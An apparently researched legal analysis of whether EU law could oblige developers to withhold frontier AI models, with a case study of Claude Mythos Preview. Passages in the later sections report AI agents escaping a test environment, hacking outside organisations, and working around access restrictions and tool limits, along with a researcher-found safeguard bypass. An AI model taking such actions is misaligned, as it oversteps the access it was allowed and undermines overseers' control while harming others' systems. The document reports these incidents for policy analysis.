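| Point to settle | Luxembourg's mandatory bid rule | A rule against releasing frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| When does the duty begin? | When someone gains 33.3% of the voting rights in a listed company | How capable must a model be, and who measures it? |
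| What must the party do? | Offer to buy all the remaining shares | Withhold the model from everyone, or only from the general public? |
| What standard applies? | Normally the highest price the bidder paid for the same shares in the previous 12 months | What evidence is enough, and how much risk may remain? |
| What about existing cases? | Under the directive's preamble, the duty should not cover control acquired before the national law took effect | Must developers withdraw models that are already available? |

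A court that answered the questions in the last column would be making the kind of choices the Court of Justice refused to make in *Audiolux*. It would also have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and developers would not know their obligations until the judgment. The EU legislature has already regulated the most capable models in the AI Act, so the court would be adding a condition to the legislature's system.

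A smaller problem is that the rule would bind private companies. *Mangold* affected a private employer, and in *Cussens* (2017) the Court held that the prohibition on abusing EU law applies to private parties even without national legislation. But in both cases the principle removed an advantage that someone claimed under existing rules, whereas a release ban would impose a new condition on otherwise lawful conduct.

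*Sturgeon* is supporters' best precedent. But the regulation on air passengers already set the amount of compensation for cancelled flights, and the Court extended that scheme to passengers in a comparable position. A similar argument for AI would need an existing EU rule that required proof of safety for some models but not for comparable ones. Without such a rule, the claimant would be in much the same position as the shareholders in *Audiolux*.

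## The EU AI Act: where a duty for frontier models could attach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a claimant more to rely on than the shareholders had in *Audiolux*. It places duties on companies that supply the most capable models, and it lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. Since a power over frontier AI already exists, a court would have to decide whether precaution can turn it into a duty.

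The Act treats models separately from AI systems. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. Frontier AI falls mainly under the rules on models, which leave the authorities more discretion than the rules on systems do.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, simplified documentation for smaller companies and prohibited systems that generate non-consensual intimate material. The core duties for frontier models stayed the same.

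### What companies must do

The strictest rules on models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

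The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The European Commission is reviewing this threshold. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission must reject an unsubstantiated argument.

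The developer bears the burden of proof on this one point. But the classification only adds duties, and the developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

Article 55 contains four of these duties. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
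- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The second duty comes closest to precaution because it covers "possible" risks, but Article 55 does not state how much risk may remain after mitigation. Article 9(5), which applies to high-risk AI systems, is clearer. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* notes that it requires companies to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and concludes that they should not deploy a system if they cannot.

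The Act does not mention the precautionary principle, either for systems or for models.

### The Code of Practice on unacceptable risk

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), drafted by independent experts, mentions the precautionary principle. The Code is voluntary. Companies may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that do not follow it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

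In that chapter, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that nobody can yet fully assess. The practical consequence is modest, in that signatories should take account of how quickly models are spreading and improving when they identify risks.

Measure 4.2 of the chapter is much closer to a duty to withhold. Signatories undertake to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, a signatory must deal with them before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

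The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets, usually levels of dangerous capability. It must allow a safety margin for uncertainty about the risks, the tests and the safeguards. The Commission can question the criteria, but the Code contains no common limit that a court could apply as it applied the exposure limit for paraquat. A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

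### What the Commission can do

Under Article 88, only the Commission may supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It acts through its AI Office.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if it lacks enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model.

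Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the company's own employees have.

The power to restrict a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission "may request" that a company:

- comply with its general duties under Articles 53 and 54
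- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

If a company does not comply with a requested measure, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to fines for breaching the company's duties and for obstruction. In August 2026, The Next Web quoted Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own".

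Article 93 does not make clear when the Commission may ask for a restriction, because the requirement of "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the point on mitigation. One recital, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, describes restriction and withdrawal as ways to enforce companies' obligations (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). A company that had met its obligations could therefore argue that the Commission had nothing to enforce. The Commission could answer that a company has not met its Article 55 obligation to mitigate a systemic risk if the risk is still serious.

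The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures may include preventing a company from making a model available. But the Commission must first find, on an initial view of the evidence, that the company has infringed the Act, so it cannot act on serious doubts about a model if the company appears to have followed the rules.

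A company might also challenge this emergency power on the ground that succeeded in *Artegodan*, that the Commission lacked the power to act. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither provision expressly mentions orders to keep a model off the market. If a court held that the Commission had given itself a new power, the order would be invalid even if the risk were urgent.

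### The argument for a duty, step by step

The best argument modelled on *Artegodan* has five steps.

1. Article 1 of the AI Act aims to ensure "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights".
2. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) supports this aim. Article 114(3) calls for a high level of protection in internal market legislation on health, safety, the environment and consumers. Article 168(1) requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies, and Article 169 concerns the health and safety of consumers.
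3. Precaution is a general principle of EU law that serves this level of protection, so the Commission must respect it when it uses its powers under the Act.
4. Article 93 gives the Commission power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
5. If an evaluation raises serious doubts about a model's safety, the Commission must therefore use that power. "May" in Article 93 becomes "must".

The first step is sound but incomplete. Article 1 also aims to promote the use of AI and support innovation, so the Commission has to pursue several goals at once. The Court of Justice gave the legislature more room for judgment in *Blaise* partly because it had to do the same.

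For the second step, Article 168(1) is more useful than Article 114. Article 114 is one of the Act's two legal bases, but its third paragraph covers the Commission's proposals and the legislation that Parliament and the Council adopt, not how the Commission later enforces that legislation. Article 168(1) covers both the definition and the implementation of EU policies, and its predecessor served the same purpose in *Artegodan*. However, Article 168(1) protects only human health.

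The third step needs no new derivation, since the General Court has repeated its definition of the precautionary principle for more than twenty years. The fourth step supplies the competence the Commission lacked when it withdrew the slimming drugs. The difficulties are in the fifth step and in deciding which AI risks the principle covers.

### Cyberattacks, misuse and loss of control

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission applies the rules on systemic risk to cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. *Artegodan* covers public health, safety and the environment, so the two lists overlap only partly.

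A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital or contaminates drinking water clearly threatens health, but one that steals a company's data usually does not. A regulator relying on precaution should therefore identify what the attacker could damage and who could be hurt, rather than treat every improvement in hacking ability as a threat to safety.

Misuse raises a different problem because a person has to choose to do harm. A precautionary measure would still survive a developer's argument that the criminal is responsible and the model is only a tool, because the Act covers reasonably foreseeable effects. The antibiotics in *Pfizer* also became dangerous partly because of how other people used them. Someone else's choice does make the harm less certain, and the regulator can consider that when deciding how strict a measure should be.

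Loss of control fits the idea of safety well if a model could injure people or disable essential services. Evidence is the harder issue, because the court in *Pfizer* excluded conjecture.

The Act's definition of systemic risk extends beyond health to public security and society as a whole, so the Commission can act against such harm under Article 93 without relying on *Artegodan*. A claimant trying to compel the Commission to act would have a weaker case on these risks than on health risks, because the treaty provisions behind the general principle contain little about public security.

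Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A developer might also argue that this definition excludes precaution, which usually concerns harms whose probability is unknown. But the court in *Pfizer* described risk in terms of probability too, and it did not require the Council to calculate one.

### From "may" to "must"

The case for reading Article 93 as a duty starts with the phrase "necessary and appropriate". If the Commission concludes that restricting a model is necessary and appropriate, it is hard to see why the Commission should be free to do nothing. On this reading, the Commission has discretion to decide whether a restriction meets that test, and "may" only gives it the power to act.

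The threshold of "serious and substantiated concern" supports this reading. It resembles the "serious doubts" in *Artegodan* and does not require proof that harm will occur. The legislature seems to have expected the Commission to act while the science was still uncertain.

However, the Act uses different language elsewhere, and the contrast looks deliberate.

| Provision | When it applies | What the authority does |
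|---|---|---|
| Article 79, on AI systems | A national authority finds that a system that may pose a risk does not comply with the Act | It **must** require correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Article 82, on high-risk AI systems | A system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | It **must** require the company to remove the risk |
| Article 92, on models | The AI Office wants to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk | It **may** evaluate the model |
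| Article 93, on models | A measure is necessary and appropriate | The Commission **may** request it |

Article 82 is a particular problem for the claimant because it creates the kind of duty the claimant wants, even for a product that follows all the rules, but only for high-risk AI systems. A court that read the same duty into Article 93 would remove a distinction the legislature drew, and a general principle does not allow a court to give a text a meaning it cannot support.

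Article 93 also lets the Commission choose between measures. It may ask for mitigation instead of withdrawal, or accept binding commitments from the company and close the matter. Even if the Commission had to act, a claimant could not normally insist on a particular measure.

A narrower duty is easier to defend. Suppose an evaluation has found a serious and substantiated risk to health, the company's safeguards have failed and no lesser measure would work. If the Commission still did nothing and gave no good reason, a court could find a manifest error of assessment in how it used its discretion, without reading "may" as "must".

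The claimant might do better to challenge an earlier stage. If the scientific panel issued an alert and the AI Office ignored it, the Office would breach the duty of careful examination that Donati describes. A court could then require a proper examination, which might lead to an evaluation and later to a restriction.

### The missing authorisation system

The pesticide cases depended on a rule that nobody could sell a pesticide without approval. The AI Act has no such approval system for models. A company notifies the Commission that its model has reached the threshold, and a lack of response from the Commission does not count as permission.

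After *Audiolux*, courts are unlikely to use the precautionary principle to create the system missing from the Act, especially since the legislature considered frontier models and chose notification, duties on companies and later enforcement.

A prohibition that the EU added in July 2026 shows how much detail a rule against release can need. A company may not place an AI system on the market if its purpose is to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The text specifies what counts as consent, how easily users must be able to produce the images for the ban to apply, and when editing a picture does not count as manipulation. A court could not reasonably derive all this from a general principle.

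### Duties on the company itself

The definition of the precautionary principle in *Artegodan* binds "competent authorities", so the principle does not by itself forbid a company from releasing a model. A direct duty on companies is even harder to accept if breaching it can lead to a fine, because a company must be able to tell from the law what conduct could be penalised.

But Article 55 already binds companies, and a court could interpret it in light of precaution. If the only effective way to mitigate a serious systemic risk is to keep a model off the market, the duty to mitigate arguably includes a duty to withhold it. This requires less of the court than changing "may" to "must", since Article 55 provides that companies "shall" assess and mitigate possible risks.

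The Code of Practice supports this interpretation. It treats restriction and withdrawal as ordinary ways of dealing with unacceptable risk, and many leading developers have signed it. The Code does not bind the courts, but a signatory would find it difficult to argue that withholding a model has nothing to do with mitigating risk.

Article 55 is the most promising place in the Act for a duty to withhold, but the duty would be limited. The article does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a court would probably intervene only if the company had ignored a risk, failed to follow its own criteria or relied on safeguards that plainly did not work.

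### Views on wider use of precaution

Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, wants precaution to guide innovation as well as the interpretation of legal texts. She argues that authorities could use it to stop the deployment of some AI systems where the science does not allow a full assessment. Her example is deepfake technology on platforms that children use. Nobody yet knows its full psychological effect on them, and labelling the images as artificial may not protect them enough.

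Gulotta accepts that this could slow innovation, but she considers that unavoidable in at least some cases because action after a violation of fundamental rights comes too late. The argument is strongest for irreversible harm. It does not establish where an authority would get the power to stop deployment if the Act does not provide it.

Teichmann sees precaution as already built into the Act. In his account, the prohibitions in Article 5 in effect apply the precautionary principle, while the lighter rules for less dangerous systems reflect proportionality. He does not argue against using precaution more widely, but his account supports those who do. If the legislature has already decided where caution justifies a ban, a court that added another ban would upset that balance.

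That objection is persuasive for uses of AI that the legislature considered and left mostly unregulated, but weaker for frontier models. The legislature could not list their dangers in advance, so it gave the Commission flexible powers to deal with new ones. Precaution can properly guide how the Commission uses those powers.

### Who could bring a case

Someone who wants a model withheld also needs a court that will hear the case. The TFEU offers three main routes, all difficult for ordinary people.

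Under Article 263, member states can ask the EU courts to annul a decision without showing that it affects them. Individuals and organisations can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of direct and individual concern to them. Since *Plaumann* (1963), individual concern has meant that the decision affects them because of qualities or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else.

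This test disadvantages people who fear a catastrophe. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. The Court of Justice refused to hear the claim because climate change affects everyone in one way or another. It would probably refuse to hear a claim about a frontier model's risk to the whole population for the same reason. The special procedure that helped environmental groups challenge pesticide approvals covers only measures that may conflict with environmental law.

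Article 265 lets a claimant sue an institution for failing to act, but the claimant must first call on it to act. If the institution does not define its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. Individuals can sue only if the missing measure would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them in much the same way as Article 263 requires. The claimant must also show that the institution had a duty to act, which is a problem because Article 93 uses the word "may". If the institution gives a reasoned refusal, the claimant must seek annulment of that refusal instead.

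The third route is a reference from a national court under Article 267, as in *Blaise*. This avoids the rules on individual concern. But the Court of Justice held in *T. Port* (1996) that a national court cannot use the procedure to obtain a ruling that an EU institution has failed to act. A national court could still ask whether the duty to mitigate in Article 55 can require a company to withhold a model.

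This question might arise if an injured person sued a developer. In *Muñoz* (2002) the Court of Justice allowed a trader to enforce an EU regulation against a competitor in the civil courts. The developer would reply that the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models. It is unclear whether that power also prevents private claims.

The Act's own complaint procedures do not fill the gap. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority, but that authority can only ask the Commission to enforce the rules on models. Companies that build products on a model may complain to the AI Office directly. If their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let them comment before it closes the case. Most of these companies depend on access to models, so they have little reason to ask for a withdrawal.

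A member state is therefore the most realistic claimant, as Sweden was in the paraquat case.

**Example – a member state asks the Commission to act**

Suppose the AI Office evaluates a model that is already on the market. In controlled tests, the model helps people with little training plan an attack on a water treatment plant, and its safeguards are easy to bypass. The Commission takes no action, and a member state formally asks it to restrict the model.

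If the Commission does not reply within two months, the member state can sue for failure to act. The state would have to persuade the court that this evidence obliged the Commission to respond.

If the Commission refuses because the company has installed new safeguards and independent experts have tested them, the member state can seek annulment of the refusal but would probably lose, even if other experts still had doubts.

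If the Commission refuses because European companies rely on the model, and does not address the test results, the member state has a much better case. A court could annul the refusal. The Commission would then have to reconsider, but the court itself would not restrict the model.

### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on companies began to apply. It was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

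An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the investigation in October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

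In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission had not confirmed this by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

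The companies' main defence will probably be the research exemption in Article 2(8), which covers research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute this because the incidents happened during testing.

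The Commission can argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

The other argument is better. Article 55 requires companies to address risks that stem from a model's development, and that requirement would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. A company could answer that the duty begins only when the model reaches the market, and then requires the company to look back at how it developed the model. Both readings are possible. The exemption helps a company much less if the model involved was already on the market when the incident happened.

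Precaution might help a court choose between these readings, because the narrower exemption protects better against a danger that has already appeared. But a court could not use precaution to remove the exemption. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should amend the Act to cover the testing phase.

The exemption also affects when a duty to withhold could begin. A developer that keeps an unreleased model for research is largely outside the Act, even if the model is dangerous. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can apply to a model used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that withheld a model from customers but used it in such processes might therefore still have to assess and mitigate its risks.

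## Claude Mythos Preview: testing the duty on a real release

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. No court has ruled on these events, but Anthropic published much of the evidence a court would need to decide a claim that a company had a duty to withhold such a model.

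### How Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

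According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained that the aim was to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

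On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. They pass requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Selected users received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

Anthropic therefore delayed general access to a model of this class by about two months, and it still restricts the hacking capabilities. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

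### Did any law require the delay?

No law in force in April appears to have required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. New York had removed its prohibition on risky releases in March, and the EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. Anthropic also said the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

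Article 55 of the AI Act already required companies to mitigate systemic risks, a duty that could arguably include withholding a model. But Anthropic did not give that duty as its reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, and the European Commission could not enforce it until August.

The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to publish an assessment when its own policy required one. Even if that is right, the policy is voluntary, so anyone suing Anthropic would need a law to rely on.

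In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint".

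A legal order came only after the general release. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

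Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a discovery by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

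The government relied on an existing power, so it did not need a general principle of precaution. An EU court reviewing a similar order would probably have asked why it covered one developer's models when other models could do the same thing. The court would also have looked for reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but this is Anthropic's account. The government may have had information it did not share, or may have feared that the technique would lead to a more serious one.

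### What the tests showed about hacking

A cyberattacker usually has to find a vulnerability and then develop an exploit, meaning a way to use the vulnerability to do something unauthorised. Mythos Preview's advantage was much clearer in developing exploits.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested Mythos Preview on vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser that Mozilla had already fixed in a later version. Anthropic's previous model had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

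Outsiders could not check most of this. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic did pay security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the vulnerability the same severity rating as the model had.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported an independent test of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

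The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had considered the two models equal, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

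Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the increase may reflect a sudden rise in company spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found only one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

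This uncertainty has only a limited effect on the case for withholding the model, because the evidence for its skill at exploit development is strong. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release.

### Would this evidence have met the EU test?

Under *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, an authority needs more than conjecture but does not need proof. The evidence on hacking would probably have met that standard. Researchers had tested the model itself, whereas the Council banned bacitracin zinc largely because of research on other antibiotics. One of the testers was a government body with no interest in selling the model.

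A court would still have to extrapolate from the tests, which did not show that criminals would get past real defences or that anyone would be hurt. Some evidence supports the first inference. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, but that its 2026 edition describes real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level actors. For the second, a regulator relying on *Artegodan* would have to connect the hacking to people's health or safety.

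OpenAI's earlier decision to delay GPT-2 would have been much harder to defend as a legal requirement. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI did not know what effect a machine that wrote text on demand would have, while Anthropic had found specific vulnerabilities in specific programs. A company may act on a general worry about its own product, but a regulator needs scientific support for the risk.

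Meeting the test would only have allowed an authority to act. To find a duty, a court would have needed something like Article 55. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without new safeguards, a court could reasonably have held that it had failed to mitigate a known risk. Few cases would be stronger, because Anthropic's own tests had shown the danger and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

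The same duty would have been much less useful against the June release. Outside testers, whom Anthropic had offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour), had found none in more than 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. A claimant could cite this progress, but Article 55 requires mitigation rather than perfect safeguards, and a court would be reluctant to rule that the company should have waited another month.

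### Biological misuse

The best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory found no clear effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

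Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task.

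The models in the trial were older than Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the new model could significantly help someone with a basic science education to produce a known biological or chemical weapon. It put the risk of catastrophe, after safeguards, at "very low but not negligible". It did not think the model could provide similar help with new kinds of weapons. In one exercise, nobody who used the model produced a catastrophic plan without critical flaws.

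By June, Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough, so Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

A court could call this risk more than hypothetical, because researchers have identified how the harm could happen and measured some of the relevant skills. An authority could also act on a low probability because a pandemic would be so severe. However, the trial weakens the case for keeping a whole model off the market, as does the obvious lesser measure of blocking requests about biology. The case for requiring more tests is stronger, since a result from mid-2025 cannot establish what later models can do.

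### Loss of control

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives direct evidence that models sometimes do things their developers did not intend. It describes cases from the company's own testing and work, some involving US government websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools.

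The company said the cases it found had minimal impact. It considered them significantly less severe than the hacking incidents it reported in July and September.

Anthropic had already warned about this kind of behaviour in April. It described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what the company intended. But it rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour, though still very low, as higher than for earlier models because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

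A court could accept that models get around restrictions, and that this may harm other people's systems. But it would have to extrapolate a long way from a wrongly submitted form to conclude that a particular model might cause a catastrophe or resist being shut down.

A duty to withhold models from the public would also leave much of this risk in place. The incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, so they could have occurred even if Anthropic had never released the models. Limits on what a model can reach during testing would be more relevant, although the AI Act's research exemption may make them harder to require.

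| Risk | What researchers or developers have observed | What remains extrapolation | Could a court call it more than hypothetical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Working exploits and a complete attack on a simulated network | Success against well-defended systems, and injury to people | Yes, and the evidence could support limits on general access |
| Biological misuse | No significant effect on beginners in 2025, and stronger scientific skills since | Help with a real weapon from a newer model | Probably, but it better supports targeted safeguards and further tests |
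| Loss of control | Unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact | Catastrophic harm, or a model that people cannot stop | Yes for limited harm to computer systems, but probably not yet for catastrophe |

### What is a two-month delay worth?

A developer that does not yet know how dangerous its model is has to weigh the harm a delay might prevent against the benefits it would postpone.

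**Example – a two-month delay with invented figures**

A developer has a model with strong hacking skills. It can release the model to everyone now, or give it only to selected defenders for two months. All the figures below are invented.

The delay costs €300 million. Of this, €200 million is lost economic benefit. The other €100 million is lost defensive benefit, because organisations outside the selected group cannot use the model to repair their own software.

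An immediate release might lead to a wave of attacks. If the developer has released the weights, they cost €20 billion, because nobody can recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's servers, they cost €5 billion, because the developer can cut off access once it notices the attacks.

In a well-used delay, defenders repair vulnerabilities and the developer learns from tests how to improve its safeguards, which prevents 60% of the expected harm. A badly used delay, in which little of this happens, prevents only 10%.

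The expected harm avoided is the probability of the attacks times their cost times the share that the delay prevents. The delay is worthwhile if this exceeds €300 million.

| Type of release | Use of the delay | Harm avoided if the probability is 5% | Delay is worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Well used | €150 million | 10% |
| Hosted access | Badly used | €25 million | 60% |
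| Downloadable weights | Well used | €600 million | 2.5% |
| Downloadable weights | Badly used | €100 million | 15% |

At a probability of 1%, the developer should not delay in any of the four cases. At 5%, it should delay only if it plans to release the weights and will use the time well. At 20%, it should delay unless it plans hosted access and will use the time badly.

A second delay may not be worthwhile even if the first one was. Suppose another two months would raise the share of harm prevented from 60% to 65%. For downloadable weights and a 5% probability, this would avoid a further €50 million of harm but cost another €300 million.

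Nobody had a reliable figure for the probability in April 2026, so a calculation like this could not have settled the matter, but it shows what the parties would need to argue about. A claimant seeking to delay the release of weights could succeed with evidence of a fairly small probability, while one seeking to delay hosted access would need stronger evidence or a more severe harm. In both cases, the claimant should explain how the developer or its partners would use the extra time.

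Mythos Preview was a hosted model, which a developer can withdraw quickly. Anthropic received the export control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling both models. But cutting off access does not take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained. It also burdens customers, who in this case lost the models for more than two weeks.

The selective release reduced one of the drawbacks of delay, because major software companies could start repairs immediately. Smaller organisations without access had to wait for those repairs to reach them. A complete ban on using the model would have denied both groups this benefit, so a court assessing proportionality would probably regard a selective release as the less restrictive option.

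### If other developers do not wait

One company's delay achieves less if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. In April, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a comparable model, but also planned to limit it to a small group of companies. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

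In the invented example, suppose a competitor releases a similar model after one month, so that a well-used delay prevents only 20% of the harm instead of 60%. For downloadable weights and a probability of 5%, the harm avoided falls from €600 million to €200 million, which is less than the delay costs. If both companies wait, the delay is worthwhile again.

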